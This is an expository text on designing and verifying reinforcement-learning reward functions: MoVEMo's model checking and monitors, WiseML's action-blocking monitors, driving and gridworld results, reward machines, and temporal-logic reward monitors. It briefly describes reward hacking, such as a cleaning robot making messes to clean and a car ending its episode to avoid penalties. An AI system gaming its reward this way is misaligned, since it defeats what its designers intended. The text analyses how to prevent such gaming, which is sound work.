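In the GO4RES parking formula, a minimum in the wrong place let one sensor cancel another's warning. A program could catch such a mistake if the designer wrote down what the formula has to guarantee, for example that the cost is always high when either sensor reads a short distance. In 2018, Mallozzi and colleagues built a method around this idea and named it MoVEMo after its four steps: model, verify, enforce and monitor.

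MoVEMo starts from a trade-off in how much knowledge of the task to put into a reward function. More knowledge can make the function harder to exploit and quicker to learn from. For instance, a robot rewarded for each act of cleaning may make a mess so that it can clean it up, and a further condition on the reward could remove this incentive. But each added condition is another chance to make a mistake, and a long reward function is hard to check by reading.

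The method works as follows:

1. The designer draws each goal as a state machine in UPPAAL, a model checker.
2. The designer writes requirements for the reward in temporal logic, and UPPAAL searches the model for a violation. If it finds one, the designer corrects the model and tries again.
3. A translator turns the finished model into a runtime monitor, which sends the agent its rewards during training.
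4. The monitor also records which states the agent visits.

### State machines with clocks

Uppsala University and Aalborg University jointly developed UPPAAL and first released it in 1995. Its state machines are *timed automata*, which *A Tutorial on Uppaal* (Behrmann, David and Larsen, 2004) defines as finite-state machines with clocks. The tutorial's example is a lamp that can be off, low or bright. Pressing the button when the lamp is off turns it to low and sets a clock to zero. A second press within five time units makes the lamp bright, while a later one turns it off. The clock lets the automaton respond to the same event in the same state in two different ways.

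Each arrow between states can have a label with three parts. The first names a *channel*, which lets two automata move together. One sends a signal on the channel (written "!") and the other receives it (written "?"). The second is a *guard*, a condition that must hold before the automaton can follow the arrow. The third is an *update*, which changes variables or resets clocks. In the lamp example, a second automaton represents the user and sends "press!". The guard on the lamp's clock then determines whether the lamp becomes bright or goes off.

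### A reward function with two values

Mallozzi and colleagues explain their method with a network of two small automata. One represents the environment. It sends an event and sets the variable x to the environment's current value. The other represents the reward function. When it receives the event, it sets the reward to 1 if x is at most 20 and to −1 if x is greater. They state two properties, where ∨ means "or":

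$$AG(\text{reward} = 1 \,\vee\, \text{reward} = -1)$$

$$AG(x > 20 \Rightarrow \text{reward} < 0)$$

The first rules out any third value, and the second requires a negative reward whenever x is above 20. UPPAAL's documentation page *Semantics of the Symbolic Queries* uses "A[]" for AG. UPPAAL checks such a property in every state the model can reach, and a single bad state refutes it. On request, the tool also outputs the path to that state, so the designer can see what went wrong.

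The environment automaton can produce any value in its range, whatever the agent does, so a designer can check a reward function without a model of the road, the car or the learning algorithm. A verified property holds for every policy, including ones nobody expected the agent to learn.

Even two small automata can contain errors. According to the *Semantics* page of UPPAAL's documentation, the tool tests the guards on both automata before it runs either update. If x is 10 and the environment changes it to 30, the reward automaton still compares the old value, 10, with 20 and sets the reward to 1. The second property then fails because x is 30 while the reward is 1. UPPAAL also checks properties in the initial state, so the first property fails unless the reward variable starts at 1 or −1.

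Mallozzi and colleagues say that their example satisfies both properties, so they may have simplified the diagram for print. The designer can fix the printed version by removing the two guards and putting the comparison in the update, as "reward := 1 if x ≤ 20, otherwise −1". UPPAAL runs the sender's update before the receiver's, so this version uses the new x. An engineer who copied the printed diagram into UPPAAL would get a counterexample straight away and could make this change before training anything.

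### From the model to the monitor

UPPAAL checks a model, but a learning agent needs a running program to send it rewards. MoVEMo uses LARVA, a tool that Colombo, Pace and Schneider, in *LARVA*, present for checking Java programs while they run. Schneider is also an author of MoVEMo. LARVA has its own kind of automaton, with events and timers, and compiles it into a Java monitor. Mallozzi and colleagues translate each part of the UPPAAL model by a fixed rule:

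| UPPAAL model | LARVA monitor |
|---|---|
| Channel | Event listener, which responds to events in the simulator or the real environment |
| Guard | The same guard |
| Update | The same update, which can also run a program, such as one that sends the reward to the agent |
| Clock | Timer |

The simulator or the real world now supplies the values that the environment automaton supplied during checking. In the small example, the monitor waits for the agent to act, compares x with 20 and sends the agent 1 or −1.

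Mallozzi and colleagues say the monitor's rewards are guaranteed to meet the requirements because the monitor behaves like the verified model. They describe and implement the translation rules, but they do not prove that the rules preserve behaviour. The small example shows why a proof would be useful. A LARVA guard can read values that arrive with the event, so the monitor can compare the new x with 20, whereas the UPPAAL guard compares the old one. The monitor and the model can therefore produce different rewards for the same step, even though their diagrams have almost identical labels. Here the monitor would do what the designer wanted and the model would not, but in another project the model could be right and the monitor wrong.

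Other researchers also generate reward code from formal descriptions. Qian and Mitsch derive the safety-related parts of a reward function from verified models of hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli build monitors from temporal-logic formulas. These monitors measure how well a run meets a requirement, so the agent gets frequent rewards instead of a single one at the end.

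### Learning to drive in TORCS

Mallozzi and colleagues tested MoVEMo in TORCS, an open-source car-racing simulator. The agent controls steering, acceleration and braking, each over a continuous range of values. Plain Q-learning needs a list of separate actions to compare, which quickly gets long. In *300 lines of python code to demonstrate DDPG with Keras*, yanpanlau (2016) calculates that 36 steering positions and 60 speed settings make 2,160 combinations.

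The study therefore used Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an algorithm with two neural networks. One network, the actor, takes the state and outputs the controls. The other, the critic, estimates the value of those controls by a form of Q-learning, and training adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate. Mallozzi and colleagues modified yanpanlau's program to accept rewards from the LARVA monitor.

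The agent's inputs are its position across the track, its angle to the track, its forward speed, its damage, 19 distances to the track edge and 36 distances to other cars. The designers modelled five goals:

| Goal | States | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the middle of the lane | Centre, near the limit, off the road to the left, off the road to the right | Depends on the distance from the centre, with an extra penalty if the agent keeps steering the wrong way |
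| Keep a certain speed | Going straight, curve | Depends on the difference from 100 km/h, or from a lower speed if there is a curve ahead |
| Avoid damage | Normal, damage | Fixed penalty each time the car takes damage |
| Avoid getting stuck | Stuck | Penalty for not going forward, and encouragement to try hard steering |
| Avoid other cars | Several distances on each of the car's four sides | Penalty for being close to another car |

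When other cars are on the track, the middle may be the wrong place to drive. The model then moves the target position towards the free side. The UPPAAL model includes this rule, so a single check covers driving with and without opponents.

The car is always in one state of each automaton, and each of these states has its own reward. The monitor combines the rewards into a single number, but Mallozzi and colleagues do not give the formula. Even with the goals expressed as automata, the designer still has to decide how much damage is worth how much speed, as with any weighted sum.

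The "stuck" state also depends on how long the car has been moving slowly, which is not among the agent's inputs. The agent can therefore receive different rewards for identical sensor readings, and it cannot tell these situations apart without some memory. Reward machines address this problem.

Mallozzi and colleagues report six automata with a total of 21 states, but the goals as described seem to need eight automata, one for each of the first four goals and one for each of the car's four sides. They also give the speed goal three states but name only two. Mallozzi's doctoral thesis, *Designing Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2021), reprints the study with both counts unchanged, so another team would have to guess at parts of the model to rebuild it.

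### Checking a continuous signal in steps

UPPAAL can't search over decimal numbers when it checks an "always" property. The designers therefore gave each signal a lower limit, an upper limit and a step size, and the tool checked every combination of the resulting values.

Verification can miss a fault that occurs only at values between the model's steps. Suppose the goal speed is 100 km/h and the designer wants a negative reward for any shortfall of more than 10 km/h, but the code computes the reward as 12 minus the shortfall. A car at 89 km/h has a shortfall of 11 and earns +1, which breaks the requirement. If the model includes only speeds that are multiples of 5, the smallest shortfall above 10 is 15, which earns −3, so UPPAAL finds no violation. A small enough step would expose the fault but make the search longer, since halving the step for three signals multiplies the number of combinations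 by about eight.

The limits of the range matter too. Behrmann and colleagues say that the 2004 version of UPPAAL discarded any state in which a variable left its declared range. If a designer had declared a speed range that ended at 150 km/h, UPPAAL would have missed every fault at higher speeds without warning them.

It is also unclear how much of the driving model the check covered. Mallozzi and colleagues list track position, speed, angle and damage as examples of the signals they modelled, but they do not mention the sensors for other cars, which four of the automata would need.

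### Two properties, one of them empty

Mallozzi and colleagues say that checking properties helped them fix mistakes in their reward functions, and they print two of the properties. The first is about speed on a straight road. In words, they require a negative speed reward whenever the car's speed is more than 10 km/h away from the goal. In symbols, with ∧ for "and", v for the car's speed and v* for the goal speed, the property is

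$$AG\big(\text{straight} \,\wedge\, (v^{*} - v > 10) \;\Rightarrow\; R_{\text{speed}} < 0\big)$$

The formula covers only cars that are too slow. At 85 km/h, the difference is 15 and the reward has to be negative. At 150 km/h, the difference is −50, which is not greater than 10, so the formula allows any reward. A faulty reward function that returns v − 90 would pass this check, since it is negative at every speed below 90. It would also return 110 at 200 km/h and so encourage the car to go as fast as possible. Replacing v* − v with its absolute value would make the formula match the verbal description.

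The second property concerns the total reward. In words, a car that is in the centre of a straight road, undamaged and within 10 km/h of the goal speed should get a positive total. The printed formula is

$$AG\big(\text{centre} \wedge \text{straight} \wedge \text{no damage} \wedge (e < 10) \wedge (v^{*} - v > 10) \;\Rightarrow\; R_{\text{total}} > 0\big)$$

where e is the speed error. If e is the absolute difference between v* and v, no car can meet both speed conditions, because one requires a difference below 10 and the other requires a difference above 10. An "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, so this property is true in every state. It would hold for a reward function that always paid −1,000.

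This is probably a misprint. The second speed condition also appears in the first property, and someone may have copied it from there by accident. The thesis reprints the formula unchanged three years later. Mallozzi and colleagues may well have checked a correct version, but the printed one would pass in UPPAAL without showing anything about the reward function.

Model-checking researchers call such a result *vacuous*. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) describes an early definition, under which a property is vacuous in one of its parts if replacing that part with any other formula would not change the result for the model. Here the property would still hold if the designer replaced "total reward above zero" with "total reward below zero".

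The problem is common in hardware design. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* quotes a 1997 observation by researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design. The researchers added that such passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment model.

Some properties are vacuous only for a particular model. If a typo in a guard keeps the car from ever entering the "curve" state, every property about curves will hold, and the designer may take this as evidence that the curve rewards are correct. Other properties are vacuous for any model. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* calls these *inherently vacuous* and shows that they are the ones that can be replaced by a simpler formula with the same meaning. If e is the absolute difference, the second MoVEMo property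 is inherently vacuous because it has the same meaning as "true".

A designer can find both kinds in UPPAAL with a second query. The query "E<>" followed by a condition checks whether the model can reach a state where the condition holds. For the second property, the condition is everything to the left of the arrow. UPPAAL would search all reachable states, find none that meet the condition and report that the "E<>" query is not satisfied. Behrmann and colleagues recommend simple reachability queries as sanity checks while building a model. In a reward model, it makes sense to run one for every "if … then" property before trusting the result.

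Without the extra condition, the second property would fail if, for example, the penalty for a nearby car could outweigh the rewards for position and speed. The designer would then have to decide whether the reward function is wrong or the requirement should apply only to an empty road.

### Results of the driving study

Mallozzi and colleagues compared their reward with the one in yanpanlau's program, which they call the benchmark reward function. In each training run, the agent had to learn to drive the track and complete 20 laps. An episode ended when the car was at right angles to the track. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

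| Reward function and track | Time (hours) | Episodes | Time in the centre (%) | Time stuck (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, no opponents | 3.4 | 302.8 | 60.9 | 5.3 |
| MoVEMo, no opponents | 2.1 | 146.2 | 83.6 | 4.6 |
| Benchmark, with opponents | 13.1 | 1312.7 | 47.3 | 29.7 |
| MoVEMo, with opponents | 12.0 | 925.7 | 61.4 | 37.2 |

On an empty track, the agent with the MoVEMo reward needed 38% less time and about half as many episodes. With other cars on the track, it needed 29% fewer episodes but only 8% less time, and it spent more of its time stuck. Mallozzi and colleagues say that driving among opponents is a harder problem and that their reward function for it needs more work.

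The two reward functions ask for different driving. Mallozzi and colleagues print the benchmark as

$$R = V\cos\theta - V\sin\theta - V\,|p|$$

where V is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track and p is its distance from the centre, which reaches 1 at the edge. A car that drives straight along the centre earns 100 at 100 km/h and 200 at 200 km/h, so the benchmark agent is learning to race. The MoVEMo agent is learning to cruise at 100 km/h and slow down for curves. Cruising may simply be easier to learn, and Mallozzi and colleagues do not report lap times.

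The printed formula also seems to lack an absolute value. At 100 km/h and an angle of 30 degrees, it gives 86.6 − 50 = 36.6 if the car points to one side and 86.6 + 50 = 136.6 if it points to the other, which is more than the 100 it gives for driving straight. According to yanpanlau, the second term is meant to minimise sideways speed, which would require a penalty in both directions.

The percentage of time in the centre is not a neutral score for comparing the two. Both rewards favour the centre, but it is often the wrong place for a racing car. In an update to the 2016 post, yanpanlau reported that a reward function does not need the centre term and that an agent can learn to cut towards the inside of bends, as racing drivers do.

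Braking may explain some of the difference in learning speed. Under the benchmark reward, braking lowers the car's speed and therefore its reward, and yanpanlau found that the agent tended not to brake. yanpanlau then made the agent brake in 10% of its exploratory steps, and it learned to slow down before turns. The MoVEMo reward function sets a lower target speed for curves, so it directly rewards the agent for slowing down there.

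The benchmark came from a similar improvement. Google DeepMind's original reward for TORCS measured only speed along the track, and some training runs with it never produced a sensible policy. In yanpanlau's view, this happened because the agent accelerated as hard as it could and hit the edge, which ended the episode before it had learned to steer. Adding the other two terms made training faster and more stable. MoVEMo's shorter training time fits the pattern of agents learning sooner when designers add knowledge of driving.

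An agent receives only the reward values, so how the designer wrote the reward function does not affect what the agent learns. If Mallozzi and colleagues had written the same rewards in ordinary Python and skipped UPPAAL, the agent should have learned just as quickly. The table is therefore evidence about the content of their reward function and not about the value of verifying it. To measure that value, they could have counted the faults UPPAAL found, or given two groups of designers the same task and only one group the model checker.

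The MoVEMo paper also presents the approach as a way to reduce reward hacking, but it doesn't test whether it does. A test could compare how often agents exploit verified and unverified reward functions, with a separate measure of whether the car drives as intended.

### Correct rewards, wrong total

The properties in MoVEMo compare the reward in a single state with zero or another fixed value. A policy depends on sums of rewards over many steps, and those sums can favour the wrong behaviour even if each reward has the right sign.

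The rule for ending episodes in the TORCS study gives another example, here with made-up numbers. Suppose a car is stuck between two others and loses 2 points per step. It can free itself in 50 steps and then earn 1 point per step for the remaining 60, for an undiscounted total of −100 + 60 = −40. It can also turn at right angles to the track, which loses 2 points and ends the episode after one more step. The best policy is therefore to turn sideways. These rewards still satisfy the rule that good states have positive rewards and bad states have negative ones, so UPPAAL would find no violation of it.

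To catch this fault, the designer would need to model how the car moves and when episodes end, and compare the returns of whole policies. That is a much larger problem than checking a table of states, and the designer would lose MoVEMo's main convenience, which is not having to model the agent's behaviour.

Within its narrower scope, the check is useful because it can catch errors before they waste a long training run. UPPAAL can find a reversed sign, a missing case or a bonus that applies in the wrong state if the designer has written a suitable property. The designer can also recheck the same properties after every change to the reward function.

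### WiseML, a monitor that can block actions

MoVEMo's monitor observes the agent but doesn't interfere with its actions. Mallozzi and colleagues suggested in 2018 that the monitor could also serve as a *safety envelope*, a layer that stops dangerous actions before the agent carries them out. *Keeping Intelligence under Control* (Mallozzi, Pelliccione and Menghi, 2018) developed this suggestion into a proposal called WiseML. WiseML separates goals, which the agent pursues through its reward, from *invariants*, which it must never break. For a car, keeping to a desired speed is a goal and staying on the road is an invariant.

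Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues built and tested a version of WiseML in 2019, described in *A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The agent proposes an action. A perception component turns the raw observations into facts such as "there is water ahead", and monitors use these facts to test the proposed action. Each monitor enforces one invariant in one context, and a *meta-monitor* switches monitors on and off as the context changes. In shaping mode, a monitor only changes the reward. In enforcing mode, it also blocks the action and either substitutes one the designer has chosen or requests another from the agent.

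Designers fill in one of four standard patterns, which software engineers derived from a large collection of real specifications. Fixed rules then convert the pattern into a temporal logic formula, so designers don't have to write the formula themselves.

| Pattern | Meaning | Invariants in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | A never happens | Never step forward into water |
| Universality | A always holds | The light is always on |
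| Precedence | B happens only after A | Turn on the light before entering a room |
| Response | Whenever A happens, B follows | If the light is off, press the switch; if the door is closed, open it |

The response pattern only requires the response to come "eventually", and a monitor can never detect a violation of a requirement that has no deadline. Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues therefore implemented a stricter rule that requires the response in the next step. They could do this because an agent facing the switch or the door in their test world can always press or open it immediately.

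The test world is a grid with two rooms, a door between them and a light switch beside the door. The agent has to get from one corner to the opposite one. A quarter of the free cells contain water, and the agent drowns if it enters one. It can't see the water in the next room until it turns on the light. The agent earns 10 for reaching the goal, loses 10 for drowning and loses 0.005 for each step. The agent with WiseML also loses 0.1 for each attempt to break an invariant.

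Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues generated 30 random grids of each of five sizes. On every grid they trained an agent ten times with WiseML and ten times without it, 3,000 runs in total. They counted a run as converged if, over several consecutive episodes, the agent reached the goal in a stable number of steps, earned a positive average reward and predicted its rewards accurately. For converged runs only, the table gives the average reduction in training steps as "time saved" and the average number of drownings per run in the last column.

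| Grid size | Converged with WiseML (%) | Converged without (%) | Time saved with WiseML (%) | Drownings without WiseML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 96.33 | 78.00 | 45.96 | 4,483.83 |
| 9 × 9 | 91.33 | 47.67 | 38.77 | 8,301.93 |
| 11 × 11 | 80.67 | 33.00 | 41.64 | 5,970.11 |
| 13 × 13 | 55.33 | 9.00 | 41.07 | 2,663.88 |
| 15 × 15 | 66.00 | 2.00 | 54.92 | 3,053.00 |

No drownings occurred in any run with WiseML. The difference in convergence is also large and grows with grid size. The time saved is less certain on the largest grids. On the 15 × 15 grids, only 2% of the 300 runs without WiseML converged, so the 54.92% figure comes from a comparison with just six runs. Those runs may have been on unusually easy grids, which could also explain why drownings without WiseML do not rise steadily with grid size.

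No agent drowned, which follows almost directly from the design. The monitor blocks every step into water, and Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues assume that the perception component always recognises water correctly. The result confirms that their program works as intended. A real robot with a camera would sometimes fail to recognise water, and the monitor would then let it walk in. The light rules show how much depends on perception even in the grid, since an agent in a dark room would not know where the water was.

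Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues attribute the faster learning to reward shaping, but WiseML also helps the agent in two other ways. It presses the switch and opens the door if the agent fails to, so the agent doesn't need to learn those two skills. It also keeps the agent alive by blocking fatal moves. In a world where a quarter of the cells are deadly, an untrained agent without WiseML seldom survives long enough to find the goal, whereas one with WiseML can keep wandering until it does. Testing blocking without the penalty, and the penalty without blocking, would show how much each contributes.

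The penalty also gives the agent a reason to learn to press the switch itself, which it would have little reason to do if WiseML pressed it without a penalty. The incentive is small, since each intervention loses the agent 0.1 points and reaching the goal earns it 10. Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues used WiseML only during training and did not test whether the trained agents could manage without it. They recommend keeping it active afterwards, because a trained agent still chooses its actions partly at random. In one of their examples, an agent without WiseML kept drowning long after its training had converged.

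In the grid, a monitor only has to look one step ahead, and the result of each action is certain. A car may become impossible to keep on the road several seconds before it leaves it, so its monitor would have to predict where each action leads. Mallozzi, Pelliccione and Menghi expected this difficulty in 2018. A careful prediction takes time, and the traffic light may turn red while the monitor is working out whether the car can cross a junction within two seconds.

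## Rewards that depend on history: reward machines and temporal logic

In MoVEMo, the reward for a stuck car depends on how long the car has been moving slowly, which the agent's sensor readings do not include. A reward is *Markovian* if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, and *non-Markovian* if it also depends on what happened earlier. A task whose parts must be done in a certain order needs a non-Markovian reward, unless the state records which parts are done.

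### Fetching coffee

Suppose a robot in a corridor of three cells has to fetch coffee and then deliver it to an office. The coffee machine is in cell 1, the robot starts in cell 2, and the office is in cell 3. The robot picks up coffee whenever it enters cell 1, and its only input is the number of its current cell.

A reward that depends only on the cell number can't express this task. If entering the office earns 1 and ends the episode, the best policy is to go straight there without coffee. If entering cell 1 also earns 1, the robot earns more by never delivering the coffee. With a discount factor of 0.9, fetching and delivering returns 1 + 0.81 = 1.81, while going back and forth between cells 1 and 2 returns 1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 5.3.

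The policy has the same problem as the reward. In cell 2, the robot should go left if it has no coffee and right if it has some. A policy that depends only on the cell number can't do both, except by choosing at random.

### What single-step rewards can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks a Markovian reward can express. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of individual runs. A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if all the policies in the set earn the same return and every other policy earns less. They proved that each kind of task includes some that no Markovian reward can express.

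One of their examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction. If all four are optimal, then every direction is an optimal action in every cell, so a robot that goes north in one cell and east in the next earns just as much.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the exact condition under which a Markovian reward can make a given set of policies the optimal ones. There must be a list of allowed actions for each state such that the set contains all the policies that stick to the lists, and no others. A reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others then makes exactly those policies optimal. No Markovian reward can therefore make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would be optimal too.

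It sometimes helps to require only that every acceptable policy score higher than every unacceptable one, and to let the acceptable policies' scores differ. Suppose there are two states with two actions each, and the only unacceptable policy chooses the second action in both. No reward can make the other three policies equal and this one worse. But if the second action earns slightly less than the first in both states, the unacceptable policy scores lowest, which may be all the designer needs.

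Abel and colleagues also provide a polynomial-time algorithm that takes an environment and a task and either returns a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm compares them with the policies that differ from one of them in a single action, then solves a system of linear inequalities. A variant of the problem that limits how many values the reward may take is NP-hard, so it probably has no efficient algorithm. They also found tasks that have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single function that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will operate in may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward function.

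They ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. So inexpressible tasks are not confined to a few contrived cases. But the experiment doesn't measure how often a designer would run into one, because people don't choose tasks at random.

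Bowling and colleagues point out that these limits apply to rewards that are Markovian in the environment's own states. One way around them is to use several reward numbers per step. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that this is enough to characterise any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. Another is to enlarge the state. If the state includes the direction of the robot's first move, a reward of 0 for repeating that direction and −1 for any other expresses the task exactly.

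### A reward machine for coffee

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, enlarge the state with a small state machine, an idea they first proposed in 2018. A reward machine has a finite set of states, including a start state u₀ and possibly some final states. At each step, a *labelling function* L turns what just happened into a set of events, such as "coffee" or "office". The machine then moves to a new state and outputs a reward:

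$$u' = \delta_u\big(u,\, L(s,a,s')\big), \qquad r = \delta_r\big(u,\, L(s,a,s')\big)$$

Here u is the machine's current state, and the robot has just moved from s to s′ by taking action a. In the general version, the machine outputs a reward function instead of a number, so the designer could, for example, penalise fast movement only while the robot is carrying coffee.

The coffee task needs two states and an end state:

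| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, no coffee yet | Coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀, no coffee yet | Anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁, has coffee | Office | End | 1 |
| u₁, has coffee | Anything else | u₁ | 0 |

In Toro Icarte and colleagues' version, the building also contains decorations that break if the robot steps on them. Their machine has an extra rule that ends the episode without a reward when this happens.

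The agent's observation now has two parts, the cell and the machine's state. Here is one episode in which the robot first tries the office without coffee:

| Step | Cell | Machine state | Move | Event | New machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | u₀ | Right | Office | u₀ | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | u₀ | Left | None | u₀ | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | u₀ | Left | Coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | u₁ | Right | None | u₁ | 0 |
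| 5 | 2 | u₁ | Right | Office | End | 1 |

In steps 1 and 5, the robot makes the same move from the same cell but gets different rewards. An agent that sees only the cell can't distinguish the two situations, but if it also sees the machine's state, it can, and the reward is Markovian again. Ordinary Q-learning then works on pairs of cell and machine state, with its usual guarantee of finding an optimal policy in the long run. With a discount factor of 0.9, going right from cell 2 has a value of 1 with coffee and about 0.66 without it, while going left without coffee has a value of 0.81.

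### Learning from imagined machine states

Pairing every cell with every machine state enlarges the table of values, and an agent that treats each pair separately learns the same facts several times. Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid this by giving the learning algorithm the machine's rules as well as its current state.

In step 1 of the episode, the robot went from cell 2 to the office without coffee and earned nothing. The program can work out from the table of rules that the same move in state u₁ would have earned 1 and ended the episode. It adds this imagined experience to the real one, and Q-learning updates both values. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of going right from cell 2 with coffee rises from 0 to 0.1, so the robot begins to learn the way to the office before it has ever picked up coffee.

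In general, the program produces one experience for each machine state u after every real step. It keeps the real s, a and s′ and computes the reward and next machine state from u. Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that Q-learning with these experiences converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every pair of environment state and machine state. The proof assumes that the environment behaves the same way whatever state the machine is in. If carrying a full cup made the robot slip more often, and the robot's own state did not include the cup, the imagined experiences would be wrong.

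Toro Icarte and colleagues' 2018 method used the same idea but kept a separate set of values for each machine state. The two methods make identical updates when the values are stored in tables. With neural networks, the newer method needs only one network, and they found that it performed slightly better.

They also tried splitting the task at the reward machine's transitions, with one policy for getting coffee and another for reaching the office. This can speed up learning, but each policy is trained to finish its own part as quickly as possible. Suppose one coffee machine is 2 steps away and 10 steps from the office, and another is 4 steps away and 3 steps from the office. The first policy goes to the nearer machine, so the whole trip takes 12 steps instead of 7.

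Another method uses potential-based shaping, with a potential computed for each machine state. The potential is minus the best return available from that state according to the machine's rules. The minus sign is meant to encourage progress. In the coffee task with a discount factor of 0.9, the potentials are −0.9 for u₀ and −1 for u₁. The printed formula therefore adds 0.09 for each step spent without coffee and 0 for picking it up, which rewards delay. Without the minus sign, the shaping subtracts 0.09 for each step without coffee and still adds 0 for picking it up. Both versions leave the best policy unchanged, but only the one without the minus sign gives useful guidance.

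*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) tested the 2018 method. In a grid of offices, the agent earned rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for visiting three places in the right order. With the reward machine, it reached the best possible score. Plain Q-learning, which used only the current position, did badly on this task and a similar one.

### When the agent cannot see the machine's state

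MoVEMo's automata work much like reward machines, but Mallozzi and colleagues do not list the automata's states among the agent's inputs. The penalty for continuing to steer the wrong way therefore depends on something the agent can't see, as the timer for a stuck car does. Q-learning would average the different rewards for identical sensor readings. In the corridor, if the robot had coffee in half of its moves from cell 2 to the office, Q-learning would estimate the reward for that move as 0.5, whether or not the robot had coffee on a given move.

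Showing the agent the automaton's state would fix most of this, but not the timer. A car that has just slowed down and a car that is about to count as stuck can be in the same automaton state with the same sensor readings. The agent would also need the clock's reading. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, restate a general test for whether the added information is enough:

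$$P(o', r \mid h, a) = P(o', r \mid o, x, a)$$

Here h is everything the agent has observed and done so far, o is its current observation, x is the machine's state, a is the action it takes now, o′ is the next observation and r is the reward. The equation holds if, given the action, the current observation and machine state predict the next observation and reward as well as the whole history does. It fails for MoVEMo's timer unless x includes the clock.

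*RMLGym* (Unniyankal, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2023) uses monitors written in the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), which describes permitted sequences of events. It turns a monitor's verdict into a reward, for example 1 for "true" and −1 for "false". In a test where a pendulum should stay within 0.5 radians of upright, the agent reached a good score after about 250,000 steps, compared with 300,000 using the environment's own reward. The agent can't see the monitor's state, but this task doesn't need memory because the current angle shows whether the pendulum is within the limit.

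In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) tested RMLGym on a task that does need memory. The agent had to visit the letters A, B, C and D on a grid in that order, and visiting a letter out of order ended the attempt. After 1,000 episodes, the RMLGym agent had not learned the task reliably, but an agent that saw the monitor's state had. The second agent also earned small rewards for completing each stage, but a version without those rewards learned the task too, so the improvement came from seeing the state.

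An agent can instead keep its own record of the past, but this is harder than reading it from a reward machine, because the agent must then learn what to remember as well as what to do. Krug and Neider gave one network the last 100 states as input, which should have covered every part of the office tasks, but it still did badly. Malegaonkar and colleagues tested networks with built-in memory on an invisible path that the agent has to find by trial and error and then remember. With a reward only for success, these networks succeeded in 14 to 20% of attempts, compared with 6% for a network without memory. Adding a bonus for exploring raised the success rate of one type of memory network from 17% to 63%, but that of another only from 14% to 18%.

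### From a formula to rewards

A designer can write the task in temporal logic and let a program build the machine. With c for "coffee" and o for "office", the coffee task is

$$F(c \wedge F\,o)$$

where F means "eventually", counting the current step. In words, the robot eventually gets coffee and, at that step or later, is at the office.

One way to build the machine is to ask after each step what still has to happen:

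1. If there has been no coffee, the whole formula F(c ∧ F o) still has to come true. This is the start state.
2. Once the robot has coffee, only F o remains, which is the second state.
3. Once it reaches the office, nothing remains. This is the accepting state.

If both events happen in a single step, the machine goes directly from the start state to the accepting state. The program then attaches rewards, usually 1 for reaching the accepting state and 0 everywhere else, which produces the reward machine from the table above. The designer should end the episode at the accepting state or give the reward only once. Otherwise, the agent would continue to receive 1 for every step in that state after the delivery.

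The machine can be much larger than the formula. To require ten errands in any order, a designer writes ten short formulas of the form "eventually, errand i is done" and joins them with AND. The machine has to distinguish every combination of finished errands, so it needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states.

### Yes/no and graded satisfaction

A formula that is only true or false leads to a sparse reward, because the agent earns nothing until it has met the whole requirement. The reward monitors that Adalat and Belardinelli published in November 2025 measure how nearly a run satisfies the formula. Each label is a number from 0 to 1 instead of a yes or no, and the operators combine the numbers:

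| Formula | Yes/no meaning | Graded value |
|---|---|---|
| Not A | A is false | 1 minus the value of A |
| A and B | Both are true | The smaller of the two values |
| Eventually A | A is true at some step | The largest value of A |
| Always A | A is true at every step | The smallest value of A |

Their program builds a monitor by working outwards from the innermost parts of the formula. For each part, it creates a *register* (a stored number) and a rule for updating it. For "eventually A", the rule keeps the larger of the stored value and the current value of A. At every step, the agent's reward is the value in the whole formula's register multiplied by a weight that the designer chooses.

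Adalat and Belardinelli proved that the number of states and transitions grows only in proportion to the length of the formula. For the ten errands, this means far fewer states and transitions, but the information they held has moved into the registers. Ten registers that each hold 0 or 1 have 1,024 combinations, and an agent that has to act differently in each case must still tell them apart.

In the printed definition, the agent's enlarged state consists of the environment's state and the monitor's state, without the registers. The monitor's state changes in the same way whatever happens in the environment, so it doesn't record events. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, one requirement is "always balanced" with a weight of 4. If the pole once tilts far enough for its balance score to drop to 0.5, this part of the reward can't exceed 2 for the rest of the episode,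 even when the pole is upright again. Two identical positions can therefore have different rewards. Adalat and Belardinelli state that a policy over the enlarged state is enough for an optimal result, but in general this is true only if that state includes the registers.

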